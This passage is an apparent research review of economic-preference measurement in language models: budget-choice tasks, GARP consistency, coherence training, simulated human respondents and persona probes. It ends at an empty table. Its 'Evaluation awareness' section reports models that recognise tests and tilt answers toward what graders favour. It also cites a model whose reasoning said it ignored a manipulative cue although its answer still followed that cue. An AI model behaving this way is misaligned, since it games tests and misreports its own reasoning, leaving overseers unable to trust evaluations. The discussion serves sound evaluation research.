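The researchers estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions and also asked the model to state its own. The stated costs matched between 24 and 60 per cent of the decisions, and the estimated costs matched between 61 and 82 per cent. This comparison favours the estimated costs, because the researchers appear to have fitted them to the same decisions they used for scoring. The two did almost equally well for Llama 4 Scout (60.4 and 61.3 per cent), but for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning the stated costs matched at most 28 per cent of the decisions and the estimated costs matched 82 per cent.

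This supports inferring a model's preferences from its choices, as budget-choice tasks do, instead of asking the model to describe them. But the estimated costs changed when Yamin and colleagues included a probability in the prompt. The models became less inclined to defer, even when they had supplied that probability themselves. A preference inferred from one version of the prompt therefore didn't fully describe the model's choices under another.

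In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether standard preference measures predict behaviour in games. Their 15 measures drew on established instruments, including a 2007 task by Fisman and colleagues in which people divide budgets between themselves and others. The models also played three games in which their own payoff conflicted with other players' payoffs and the state of the environment. In one, players decide how much to contribute to a common fund.

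Preferences estimated from the standard measures didn't consistently predict what the models did in the games. Behaviour in a game is harder to interpret, since a player may contribute out of concern for others or because it expects them to return the favour. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated each model's preferences together with its tendencies to plan only one step ahead, repeat earlier moves and make errors. An estimate based on one game helped predict behaviour in the others, which suggests that the models' choices had some stable structure that the standard measures missed. However, the prompts assigned the models 24 different personas, so that structure may come from the personas rather than the underlying model.

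Part of the mismatch between stated preferences and behaviour may come from how researchers test for it. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* points out that earlier studies relied on broad personality traits, which only weakly predict specific behaviours even in people. Asking a model whether it intends to do a specific thing would be a fairer test than asking whether it is conscientious. Similarly, a model's choices between meat and tomatoes might predict how it plans a menu even if they don't predict how it plays a game.

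The answer options also affect how closely a model's stated values match its choices. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, through pairwise comparisons, and compared each ranking with the values implied by the model's choices in written dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation varied widely. It rose substantially, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B, when the models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers excluded those answers. When the models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below because so few definite choices remained.

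Forcing a choice can create the appearance of a preference where a model would otherwise express none. But if neutral answers are allowed, a model may answer "depends" out of learned caution even when it consistently favours one side. The dilemmas in Mahajan and colleagues' study were also hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of statement rather than statements with actions. Budget-choice tasks also normally force a choice. A model must divide its 100 points and has no way to indicate that it doesn't value the goods. Researchers could add an option to let someone else divide the points and measure how often models choose it.

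### Evaluation awareness

A language model that recognises it is being tested is the counterpart of a respondent who thinks the survey doesn't matter. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 that found high levels of it in recent models.

The comparison between models and survey respondents is imperfect because they may err in opposite directions. A person who thinks her answers don't matter may answer carelessly, which would tend to lower her efficiency score. A model that recognises a test may instead favour answers that a grader seems likely to rate highly, since graders' ratings shaped it in post-training. On a budget-choice task, that would tend to raise its score.

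Wang and colleagues give two reasons why evaluation awareness is less of a threat to their results. Their models had to do the tasks they chose, and it was far from obvious which choice a grader would consider correct. Neither reason applies to budget-choice tasks, because nothing happens after the model divides its points, and a model that knows consumer theory can work out what a consistent set of answers looks like.

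Researchers could test for the problem by hiding the same choice in an ordinary task. For example, they could ask a shopping assistant to fill an online basket with two goods on a fixed budget, then compare its purchases with its allocations in an explicit exercise at the same prices. If the efficiency score were high only in the exercise, it would reflect how the model behaves when tested.

Telling the model that the stakes are real might not work. In the giraffe example, the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning described the donation as an attempt to manipulate its answer and included a decision to ignore it, but the model's estimate still fell on the side that favored the good cause. A model's reasoning can therefore express suspicion about the stakes in a prompt even when those stakes affect its answer, so its comments about a test don't reliably show whether the test affected its choices.

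## Rational choice learned from training text

A model trained on enough economics text could score near 1 on a budget-choice task without caring about food or money. Training could produce that score in at least four ways, and each would lead to different results when researchers change the task.

### Four routes to a consistent answer

One possibility is that a model has memorised some of the budget experiments economists have published over the decades. This explains little of GPT-3.5's score, because Chen and colleagues drew the exchange rates at random and earlier articles are unlikely to list answers at the same rates. But a model might remember the usual outcome of an experiment, such as how much people tend to give a stranger. It should then do well on famous experiments, but keep giving the famous answer even when researchers change the payoffs so that this answer is wrong.

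A model might instead have a general ability to solve constrained maximisation problems. It should then handle new numbers and unfamiliar stories, and do better when it can write out its calculations. But a budget question states prices and a budget without a utility function, so the solver has to supply one. Textbook exercises often use A × B, and a skilled solver that maximised this would behave exactly like the half-and-half program. Skill at maximising therefore explains why the allocations are consistent, but not why the model favours one consistent pattern over another.

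Answers might also come from phrases common in training text, such as "50-50 split". If so, they should depend heavily on the wording and format of the question and very little on what the goods are.

Finally, post-training might reward answers that look sensible. Raters usually judge answers to one question at a time, so they can't directly reward consistency across 25 budgets. They can reward a balanced division that is easy to defend, and a model that always divides things in the same balanced way will be consistent as a side effect. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same budgets to a base model and its post-trained version, since it predicts a lower score for the base model. The comparison would need care because a base model often continues a question instead of answering it, and any worked examples added to the prompt could teach it a response rule.

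These mechanisms can coexist in one network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined small language models that had memorised wrong answers from their training data on tasks such as four-digit addition. The models kept their general mechanism for addition even while producing memorised wrong answers, and the memorisation relied on that mechanism. A model that recalls the answer to one question may therefore still work out the answer to another.

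### The conjecture about even splits

Chen and colleagues suggest that frequent phrases explain why GPT-3.5 did worse with restated prices and listed options, though they call this speculative. Phrases like "50-50 split" and "equal split" are common in writing about dividing things, so the model might choose the midpoint when prices appear in an unfamiliar form. With a list of options, "all or nothing" might be the more common phrase, which would lead the model to favor the first or last option.

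Either habit would keep the efficiency score at 1 if the model followed it every time. The conjecture therefore requires the model to switch between defaults, which is possible because "equal split" can mean equal points or equal quantities.

Suppose one unit of A costs 2 points and one unit of B costs 5. A model that spends half of its 100 points on each gets 25 units of A and 10 of B. In another round the prices are 1 and 7, and the model buys equal quantities, getting 12.5 units of each. The second bundle would have cost 87.5 points at the first prices, and the first bundle 95 points at the second prices. Both costs are under the 100-point budget, so the choices violate GARP, and the efficiency score for the pair is 0.95.

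Even this version doesn't fit the social domain. Equal points give a price-response correlation of −1 and equal quantities give none, so a random mixture of the two should produce a negative correlation, but the correlation was 0.267. The results for listed options fit the conjecture better, because GPT-3.5 put everything on one good significantly more often in that format.

Researchers could start testing the conjecture with the existing data, by checking whether the allocations under restated prices cluster at 50 points or at equal quantities. Shuffling the options would show whether a model tends to choose the ends of a list or extreme bundles. A more direct test would be to train a small open-weight model further on text in which "70-30 split" is a common phrase. If the conjecture is right, the model's allocations should move towards 70-30 when the prices appear in an unfamiliar form,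 and much less when they appear in a familiar one.

Some later models are less sensitive to how the choices are presented. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* repeated the risk and social tasks with a list of 21 options. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored at least 0.994 with or without the list. With two much smaller models, the list lowered the risk score from 0.953 to 0.853 (Llama 3.1 8B) and from 0.980 to 0.902 (Qwen2.5 7B). Having to answer all 25 questions in one reply barely changed the larger models' scores, but it lowered Llama's social score from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's risk score from 0.980 to 0.739, which is close to the score for random choice in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

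This pattern is better explained by problem-solving ability than by frequent phrases, since large and small models are presumably trained on much the same phrases. It is also hard to explain if the small models' choices reflect preferences, because a ranking of outcomes should not depend on how many questions are in a prompt. The experiment did not include restated prices, so it does not show whether larger models also handle those better.

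### Familiar games with new payoffs

Researchers can separate recall from competence by making a small edit to a question that changes the correct answer, or by paraphrasing the question without changing its meaning. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains the logic for mathematics problems. A model that reasons should answer correctly after either change, while a model that relies on memory should still give the old answer after the edit and may fail after the paraphrase.

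In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on classic economic games. He presented each game in its standard form, with a new cover story, with different numbers, and with payoffs that no longer rewarded the well-known result.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing, so a responder who wants only points should accept any positive offer, though people often reject low ones. In the altered version, the responder receives 40 points for rejecting an offer, so a responder who wants only points should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it.

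The same model played both roles, so a model that always proposed an even split would never have to respond to an offer for which the best answer differed between the old and new payoffs. Bin Tareaf therefore also gave every model a fixed set of offers from 10 to 50 points, 20 times each, and looked for the offer at which it began to accept.

Of the 12 models, only the one trained to reason set its threshold where the new payoffs required. Two others moved theirs part of the way, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three had no threshold in either version. One had a threshold only under the new payoffs, but put it where people usually do in the standard game, which looks like recall of the human pattern.

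The reasoning model's success is weak evidence that reasoning was responsible, because only one such model was tested, it differs from the others in other ways too, and it completed only some of the experiments. The Qwen3 models in the study can reason before answering, but Bin Tareaf switched this off throughout. Comparing their choices with reasoning on and off would be a better test. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that gives broader support for an effect of reasoning. They found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning tokens.

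A model that solves the task as a problem should improve with reasoning. The improvement could also reflect preferences, though, because people choose more consistently when they have time to work out what they want. The written reasoning might help distinguish these two explanations. A model that writes down a utility function and maximises it is treating the question as an exercise, at least if the written steps produce the answer.

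The altered ultimatum game is informative because a model that remembers the usual answer would choose differently from one that calculates. In many standard games, both would choose the same. In the bomb risk game, which *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* also used, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box earns money, but one hides a bomb that destroys all the earnings. DeepSeek-V3 consistently opened 50. A stock phrase would suggest half, but opening half also maximises expected earnings, which are proportional to k(100 − k) for k boxes. With two bombs, a model that calculated would open 33, the new best number, while one that relied on the phrase would still open 50.

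DeepSeek also contributed exactly half its money in a public goods game, where players who care only about their own earnings should contribute nothing. A preference for halves would explain both results, but the model may have been reproducing human behaviour, since people contribute about half in the first round of such games.

Familiar formats can also trigger learned responses outside economics. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on questions phrased like riddles but containing no trick. The models used riddle-style reasoning, looking for an inventive answer, on 82.7 per cent of the genuine riddles and 49.7 per cent of the fake ones. The lower rate on the fakes shows that the models responded to the content, but all except Gemini 3.1 Pro still used riddle-style reasoning on more than a third of them. By analogy, a budget question might trigger textbook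 reasoning even when the researcher is asking what the model would like.

### Penalising incoherence

Ordinary training can produce consistency by accident, but developers can also train for it deliberately. One practical reason to do so, according to Andrews, is that others can exploit incoherent answers. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain also at 60 per cent. If it trades at those odds, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. It will then have spent $1.20 to receive $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one can be constructed against a set of probabilities if and only if those probabilities violate the laws of probability.

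Inconsistent shoppers are vulnerable in a similar way. The chooser in the earlier example, with a score of 0.8, took (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1), paying 10 each time. A trader could buy each bundle at the other set of prices for 8 and sell it to the chooser for 10, for a total profit of 4 on sales of 20. If a language model were the chooser, the person it was shopping for would lose the money. That person has good reason to want a coherent model even if the model has no preferences.

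De Finetti's and Afriat's results are representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective explains it. Andrews proposes using them for regularisation, which adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and penalise the size of any violations of the axioms. For probabilities, the penalty is the guaranteed loss per dollar of bets, which is 10 cents in the rain example, where the two tickets have a combined face value of $2. For budgets, it is 1 − CCEI. For portfolios, it is a measure of how far the choices are from fitting one set of beliefs and one utility function. None of these penalties requires human ratings or correct answers.

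Andrews considers an alternative penalty based on the trader's profit. Unlike the CCEI, this measure is positive whenever GARP fails, even when two bundles cost exactly the same. However, it can jump after a tiny change in a bundle, which makes it awkward to train on.

His paper is a proposal and contains no experiment, but it cites several studies in which training made probability judgements more coherent. In one, Kim and colleagues trained models directly on a measure of self-consistency. In another, Chandak and colleagues rewarded only accurate forecasts, and the opportunities for exploitation still shrank.

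Andrews would also describe each problem in several ways and penalise any disagreement between the answers. This makes sense for a product, but it is a problem for anyone studying preferences, because the training would directly produce the stability across wordings that researchers use as evidence of a preference.

### Training on consistent shoppers

Developers can train a model on consistent examples instead of penalising violations. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, did this with Chronos-2, an Amazon network that forecasts series of numbers and doesn't converse. They created 50,000 artificial shoppers, each making 50 purchases of three goods. For each purchase, they drew random budget shares until the bundle was consistent under GARP with all the earlier ones. They trained Chronos-2 on these histories and tested it on choices made by 154 people in a 2014 portfolio experiment,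 without training it on any of those choices.

The forecaster used 35 of a person's choices to predict the next ones. Training on perfectly consistent shoppers reduced its average error, the distance between the predicted and actual bundles, from 20.53 to 14.09 for the next choice and from 16.83 to 13.92 over the next ten. Over ten choices, the predictions improved for 121 of the 154 people. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and their mean efficiency score was 0.870, so the training helped the model predict inconsistent shoppers.

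It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from GARP, because the artificial histories also taught the forecaster that purchases must fit a budget and that money buys fewer units at a higher price. A control model trained on the same random purchases without the GARP filter would have learned both, but the experiment didn't include one.

Aguiar and Kashaev's experiment shows that a network can learn how consumers respond to prices and apply this to new people without making any choices of its own, although they did not measure the consistency of the forecasts themselves. A chat model could learn similar patterns from text and use them when asked to choose.

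### Installing a risk attitude

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster intervened more directly by training Llama 3.1 8B to have two preset attitudes to risk in their portfolio task. For each pair of portfolios, A and B, they calculated how strongly a chooser with the target attitude would favour one over the other. They then adjusted the model's weights to bring the difference between its logits for A and B closer to that value.

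The original model had a risk aversion (β) of about 0.009. The targets were 0.0045 and 0.0001, the second of which is almost risk-neutral. The first version was mainly meant to match the target attitude. The second added penalties for several kinds of inconsistency, including favouring a label, choosing in cycles and changing the odds of choosing one portfolio over another when a worse one is added. All the scores below come from portfolio questions outside the training set.

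| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated β | Label symmetry | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.009 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.994 |
| Target 0.0045, first version | 0.0045 | 0.997 | 0.587 | 0.999 |
| Target 0.0045, added penalties | 0.00456 | 0.987 | 0.800 | 0.958 |
| Target 0.0001, first version | 0.0001 | 0.606 | 0.355 | 1.000 |
| Target 0.0001, added penalties | 0.000087 | 0.994 | 0.948 | 1.000 |

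The training changed which portfolios the model would choose. According to the fitted function, the original model prefers a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 to a return of 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30, and all four trained models have the opposite preference. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the estimates. But by their own standard errors, both targets are about four standard errors from the estimates, which puts them outside the intervals. The differences are too small to affect most choices.

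Acquiring a precise risk attitude did not make the models' choices generally consistent. In the first version, the models reached their targets, but their scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives fell from 0.920 to 0.587 and 0.355. These scores recovered when Buchanan and Foster penalised violations, although the model with the target of 0.0045 remained below the original. For the target of 0.0001, the penalties may not fully explain the recovery, because the researchers also changed the scale of the logits. With a scale four times as large, the score was only 0.496 even with the penalties.

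Buchanan and Foster conclude that the model's failures of invariance can change and that training can improve the properties a preference needs. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on whether the higher scores still measure what they did before the researchers trained the model on them.

### Coached answers and acquired tastes

Suppose an employer uses a questionnaire to measure conscientiousness, and two applicants hire coaches. One coach supplies the answers employers like. The other spends a year teaching the applicant to plan her work and finish what she starts. Both scores rise, but only the second applicant has become more conscientious, and an employer who knows only that both were coached can't tell from the scores which one changed.

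The same problem arises whenever training targets a consistency score. A high score is evidence of a preference only to the extent that it is more likely with a preference than without one. If training raises the score in both cases, the score no longer distinguishes them. This applies to Llama's scores after Buchanan and Foster penalised inconsistency, and would apply to the CCEI of a model trained with Andrews's penalty. Testing with new questions in the same format doesn't solve the problem, because a model can learn a general formula for answering them.

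The argument doesn't apply to every model with a high score. OpenAI is not known to have trained GPT-3.5 on efficiency scores. Its score is doubtful instead because a simple splitting rule fits its answers. Consistency remains informative when it results from training that did not aim at it, as in the forecasting study by Chandak and colleagues.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* suggests that language models may lack an intrinsic utility function because externally imposed optimisation rules drive their outputs. But evolution and upbringing also shape people from outside, and a learned preference is no less real if it explains behaviour as other preferences do. A woman who grew up eating chillies may like hot food only because of her upbringing, yet her taste still explains what she orders and what she grows in her garden.

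Whether training gives a model preferences depends partly on what the training responds to. People acquire tastes partly from what happens when they eat. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction of text, which can teach a network what people write about chillies without giving it any tendency to favour them. It is therefore better suited to teaching a network about preferences than to giving it preferences of its own. Post-training acts on the model's own answers and can create lasting dispositions to choose, as it did for one type of question in the risk experiment.

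Buchanan and Foster tested the trained models only on portfolios, so it is not known whether Llama acquired a broader attitude to risk. Researchers could ask the same models how much insurance a family should buy, or whether someone should leave a secure job for a better-paid but less secure one. If the version trained to be nearly neutral towards risk consistently recommended taking more risk than the other version, the training would have changed more than the model's answers about portfolios.

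## Simulated human respondents

If a language model answers a budget question by portraying a person, its choices reflect what it has learned about people rather than its own preferences. GPT-3.5's efficiency scores were higher than people's, which is a success if the test measures rationality but an error if the model was simulating people.

### *Homo silicus*

Economists often work out what *homo economicus*, an imaginary person who maximises utility, would do in a given situation. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026) proposes using language models in the same way, and calls the simulated person *homo silicus*. A researcher describes the person's money, information and preferences in the prompt and observes what the model chooses.

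Horton and colleagues call language models "implicit computational models of humans" for two reasons. Developers train the models to respond to prompts much as a person would, and the training text contains a great deal of information about human behaviour, including published social science and ordinary writing about what to buy, how to bargain or how many hours to work. Horton and colleagues want to learn about people and treat the behaviour of language models as a separate subject, so their programme doesn't require a model to have any preferences.

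In one experiment, Horton and colleagues gave six games to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek, 100 times each. In these games, which Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002, one player chooses between two ways of dividing money with another. In one game, 52 per cent of the human participants chose 400 for each player over a division with a larger total. When the prompt described no particular person, none of the models chose much like the human participants. Llama tended to choose selfishly, and the other three tended to maximise the total.

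The researchers then added a sentence saying that the player cared only about fairness, only about the total payoff or only about their own payoff. With few exceptions, the models chose accordingly. Next, they looked for the mixture of these three types of player that best reproduced the human percentages. For GPT-4o, it was 53 per cent self-interested, 37 per cent concerned with the total and 10 per cent concerned with fairness.

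The mixtures were tested on new two-stage games, in which the first player either accepts a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two others. Across the four models, the mean squared error in predicting the share of people who chose each option was 0.182 without the characters and 0.094 with them.

The mean squared error fell by about half but was still large, at 0.094, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 31 percentage points. Guessing 50 per cent for each of the six original games would give a lower error, 0.074. The two-stage games may be harder to guess, so the comparison is rough, but the simulated players were clearly not yet accurate predictors. Horton and colleagues recommend them mainly for exploring ideas and planning experiments, and say researchers still need to confirm the results with people.

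In a budget-choice task, three characters with different motives could make very different choices and get the same efficiency score. When dividing money with a stranger, a self-interested chooser would keep all 100 points. One who cared only about the total would put everything on whichever person received more per point, and one who cared only about fairness would buy equal amounts for both. All three would satisfy GARP at all prices and score 1, so you can't tell from a perfect score what kind of person the model is portraying.

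### Memorised results and unrepresentative text

A model might appear to simulate people well because it has memorised published experiments. Horton and colleagues reply that although the original dictator games are almost certainly in the training data, the models' choices differed from the human results when the prompt gave them no character to play.

Horton and colleagues also checked whether their results held when the question changed. They started with a 1986 survey question about a hardware store that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, which about 82 per cent of respondents had called unfair or very unfair. They had GPT-4 answer as people with political views ranging from socialist to libertarian. They then translated the question into ten languages, changed the product and the event, and asked GPT-4 to invent versions that would produce different answers.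 In every version, characters on the right generally judged the increases fairer than characters on the left did. The translations produced one small exception, in which liberals judged them slightly fairer than moderates did.

Horton and colleagues add that memorisation can be useful. A weak economics student memorises that both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and gets the answer wrong when the payoffs change. A better student memorises the definition of an equilibrium and can apply it to new games. They think language models often resemble the better student.

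This may be enough to predict people, but it makes an efficiency score harder to interpret, because a student who applies a theory from a book fits the textbook reading.

Another criticism is that the training text comes mostly from people who write in public, and records what they say more often than what they do. Horton and colleagues reply that economists tend to ask about behavior that most people share, such as buying less when the price rises. They also point out that the text includes records of purchases and people's private reasoning about decisions.

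They also argue that a model's answer is not an average of its training text. A model trained on millions of random numbers between 0 and 1 would produce numbers across the whole range, not 0.5 every time. Pretraining rewards matching the spread of the training data, but finished models can vary much less. In the snow shovel experiment, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times for about half the combinations of political view and price, even at a temperature of 1. Answers from real socialists and conservatives would presumably vary more within each group.

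### The human role in the GPT-3.5 prompt

Chen and colleagues wanted to measure GPT-3.5's rationality, but they asked it for a simulation. They told it to act as a human decision maker and choose what it liked most. To keep it from replying that, as an AI language model, it couldn't make its own decisions, they demanded an answer in every round and warned that they would treat a missing answer as a random choice. They excluded the cases in which it still refused.

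The experiment therefore filtered out refusals in which the model spoke as an AI system. These may have been a habit from post-training rather than an accurate report about the model, but they were still its response to the question. The remaining answers came from a model playing a human. GPT-3.5 would have given the same allocations whether it favoured those bundles itself or was portraying a person who did, so the efficiency scores cannot distinguish these two cases.

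In one of the printed answers, the model seems to portray a person. When asked to divide points between money today and money in a month and to explain why, it put 75 points on today and gave as one reason that the money would help "in case of unexpected expenses or emergencies". A language model has no household expenses, so this reason belongs to an imagined person. However, the model was answering a comprehension question. For the real decisions it wrote only numbers, which the imagined person may not have influenced.

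### Human error and variety

A faithful simulation of people should reproduce their mistakes and their disagreements. GPT-3.5 did neither very well. Its choices were more consistent than people's, and its estimated preferences varied much less from run to run than people's did from person to person. Some of this uniformity comes from the experimental design, because the model's output is almost deterministic at temperature 0 and every run used the same description of the decision maker. At higher temperatures, the estimated curvature varied significantly more between runs, although its average stayed about the same.

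In separate conditions, Chen and colleagues also described the decision maker in the prompt as a woman, a man, a young child, an elderly person, someone with an elementary school education, someone with a college education, an Asian person or an African American person. None of these descriptions significantly changed the model's efficiency scores, its response to prices or its estimated preferences. Among people, both consistency and preferences differ between demographic groups. The model did not simulate children convincingly, because its choices were about as consistent when the prompt described a young child as when it described someone with a college education.

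Chen and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests that the model doesn't make worse decisions for some groups than for others. They also suggest that developers may have trained the model not to respond to demographic information. The result is evidence against the simulation reading, but there are two reasons not to treat it as decisive.

The model may have ignored the few words that changed. The study included no role that was certain to affect the answers, such as a person who hates meat, so it cannot show whether the model responded to roles at all. Demographic labels may also be weak instructions. Horton and colleagues argue that a model told to answer as a 30-year-old man has to infer how his age and sex affect the decision, and may produce a caricature. A prompt that states what he cares about leaves much less to infer.

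A defender of the simulation reading could say that GPT-3.5 was simulating the average person. People's average choices can be more consistent than their individual choices, because individual errors cancel out. Gary Becker's random households are an extreme case, since almost all of them violate GARP but their average purchases would score 1. GPT-3.5 could therefore outscore people and still accurately simulate their average.

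But in that case GPT-3.5's estimated preferences should match the average too, and they don't. Unlike people, it divided its points almost the same way in every domain.

The model might instead have been portraying an idealised person who makes no mistakes. Some older evidence suggests that language models overestimate people in this way. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a 2023 study by Aher and colleagues in which models simulated people answering ten general-knowledge questions, such as how many bones an adult has. In one case, most of the simulated people answered all ten correctly. Liu and colleagues expressed the same idea in the title of a 2024 paper, *Large language models assume people are more rational than we really are*.

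Another experiment by Horton and colleagues suggests that a prompt can remove this idealisation. They adapted a study by Ryan Oprea in which people value a set of 100 boxes, some containing money and the rest empty. In one condition, the participant receives the contents of a random box. In the other, she receives the average of all the boxes, so there is no risk and she can calculate the right value. Oprea found that people make similar errors in both conditions, such as overvaluing the boxes when few contain money and undervaluing them when most do.

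GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly gave the exact average. They showed the human errors most clearly when the prompt included "you are very bad at math". The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku deviated from the average more generally. The stronger models seem to portray a competent person unless prompted otherwise.

A model portraying a person who never errs would give the same answers as a model solving the problem correctly. GPT-3.5's high scores are therefore consistent with the simulation reading if the simulated person is idealised, but they do not support it over the textbook reading. Researchers could tell a model that the chooser is very bad at maths and see whether its efficiency score falls. A fall would show that the model can portray a poor chooser in a budget task, but not that it was portraying anyone in the original task. The closest existing test is the elementary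 school condition, which changed nothing.

### Measuring resemblance to people

Some measures of human-likeness give a model a higher score for being too uniform. Liang discusses a 2024 study in which Mei and colleagues compared models with people in several economic games. They measured how common each answer was among people and found that a model's answer was, on average, more common than a randomly chosen person's.

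Suppose 60 per cent of people give half their money to a stranger and 40 per cent give nothing. A program that always gives half would score 0.6 on this measure, while a randomly chosen person would score 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average. The program would appear more human than a real person, even though it never makes the choice that 40 per cent of people make. Liang warns that always giving the most common human answer is the best possible strategy on this measure.

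Whether this matters depends on whom the model is supposed to represent. Liang distinguishes between treating a model as one typical person, as a random draw from the population, and as a collection of characters that a prompt can select. In a budget task, a model of a typical person only has to divide the budget as people commonly do. A model of the population would also have to reproduce the spread of human efficiency scores, including those of the many people who violate GARP. A model playing a particular character should resemble the people who fit that character's description.

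Even when a model's choices match people's, it may reach them differently. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested for this in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* by giving 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a set of 140,000 choices between a standard product and a more expensive, better one. Before each choice, a sentence or two presented the purchase either as a pleasure, such as a treat after a small success, or as a practical matter, such as replacing something that had run out.

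Their predictions come from a theory by Bordalo and colleagues, on which people first decide what kind of purchase they are making and then weigh price and quality accordingly. Let p₀ and q₀ be the price and quality of the standard product and p₁ and q₁ those of the premium one. The shopper buys the premium product if

α_Q(q₁ − q₀) > α_P(p₁ − p₀),

where α_Q and α_P are the weights she puts on quality and price. Suppose a premium jar of jam costs $3 more and scores 30 points higher for quality. With a weight of 1 on price and 0.08 on quality, the improvement is worth 2.4 and she buys the standard jam. If thinking of the jam as a treat raises the weight on quality to 0.12, the improvement is worth 3.6 and she buys the premium one.

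All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was presented as a pleasure, on average more than twice as often. To test whether the models' weighting of price and quality had changed as the theory predicts, the researchers varied the prices and qualities slightly and measured how strongly the choices responded. They could do this for 10 of the models, each with five kinds of cue.

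The pleasure cue made a model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26 per cent of these 50 combinations, close to the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss had decided the direction of each effect. The models weren't choosing products at random, though, since doubling the price of the premium product relative to the standard one reduced its share of choices by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised that share by 44 points.

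Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from people's. Their evidence is indirect, because no human participants answered the same questions. If people don't change their weights as Bordalo and colleagues predict, the mismatch between the models and that prediction is weaker evidence that the models differ from people.

The prompts also opened with a shopper's request, such as "I need a chef's knife", which may have led the models to act as her assistant. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may infer a user's preferences from the context. For example, a model may infer that a shopper who is treating herself would like the better knife. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models choose by default than of how well they would portray a shopper if a researcher asked them to.

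### The respondent and the assistant

A model can portray a survey respondent or speak as the assistant character it learned in post-training. The respondent and its preferences last only as long as the prompt describes them, while the assistant returns in every ordinary conversation. If the assistant preferred tomatoes, that could affect the menus it plans and the advice it gives.

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in a 2023 *Nature* article that it is useful to think of chatbots as playing roles. On this view the assistant is also a character, which raises the question of whether different characters share anything inside the network.

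Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, investigated this in two models with public weights, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They asked each model to choose which of two tasks to complete, repeated this for thousands of tasks, and fitted a utility to each task. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that predicts a task's utility from the network's internal activity:

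predicted utility = w·x + b.

Here x is a list of numbers recording the model's activity after it reads the task, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The researchers trained the probe only on choices made without a persona prompt, which they take to be the assistant's choices. For tasks outside the training set, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

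The researchers then prompted Gemma to adopt other personas, including an evil one. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, so if the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, it should have predicted them badly. Instead, the probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.24. Across seven personas, including the assistant, a probe trained on one persona always predicted another's utilities better than the similarity of their preferences would suggest.

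They also used the probe to change Gemma's choices. While the network processed two tasks, they added the weights w to its activity for one task and subtracted them for the other. On average across six personas, the probability of choosing a task was about 5 per cent when they subtracted the weights for that task and about 95 per cent when they added them.

Gemma therefore seems to represent what its current character favours in a way that is partly shared across characters, although what is favoured differs between them. The evidence from prediction is modest for the evil persona, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in its utilities. The evidence from changing the choices is stronger, but the method did not work on Qwen. There was also almost no overlap between Qwen's default assistant and a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic.

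Changing an internal representation of value changed what the model chose, so a bare response rule is unlikely to explain the task choices. The model could still be simulating a human respondent, because a network that portrays many characters has to keep track of what each of them wants.

It is risky to attribute preferences to a model after testing it in only one role. The same weights favoured different tasks under different prompts, and Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign that all the personas leaned towards one underlying set of preferences. This counts against the idea of a single agent with its own tastes behind every role. The assistant character, which is the one most users meet, could still have preferences, but a prompt that casts the model as a human decision maker would be testing a different character.

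### Varying only the role

Researchers could find out whose choices a budget task measures by changing only the role in the prompt. A model would choose from the same 25 budgets in four versions of the task: with no role, as a human decision maker, as an AI assistant choosing for itself, and as an adviser to a named household, such as the Harris family, whose tastes the prompt would not describe. All four versions would ask for the best bundle in the same words, without the phrase about what the model likes most, which makes little sense for an adviser. Researchers would need to run each version many times at a temperature above 0 to compare the variety of the answers as well as their average.

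| Reading | Expected result |
|---|---|
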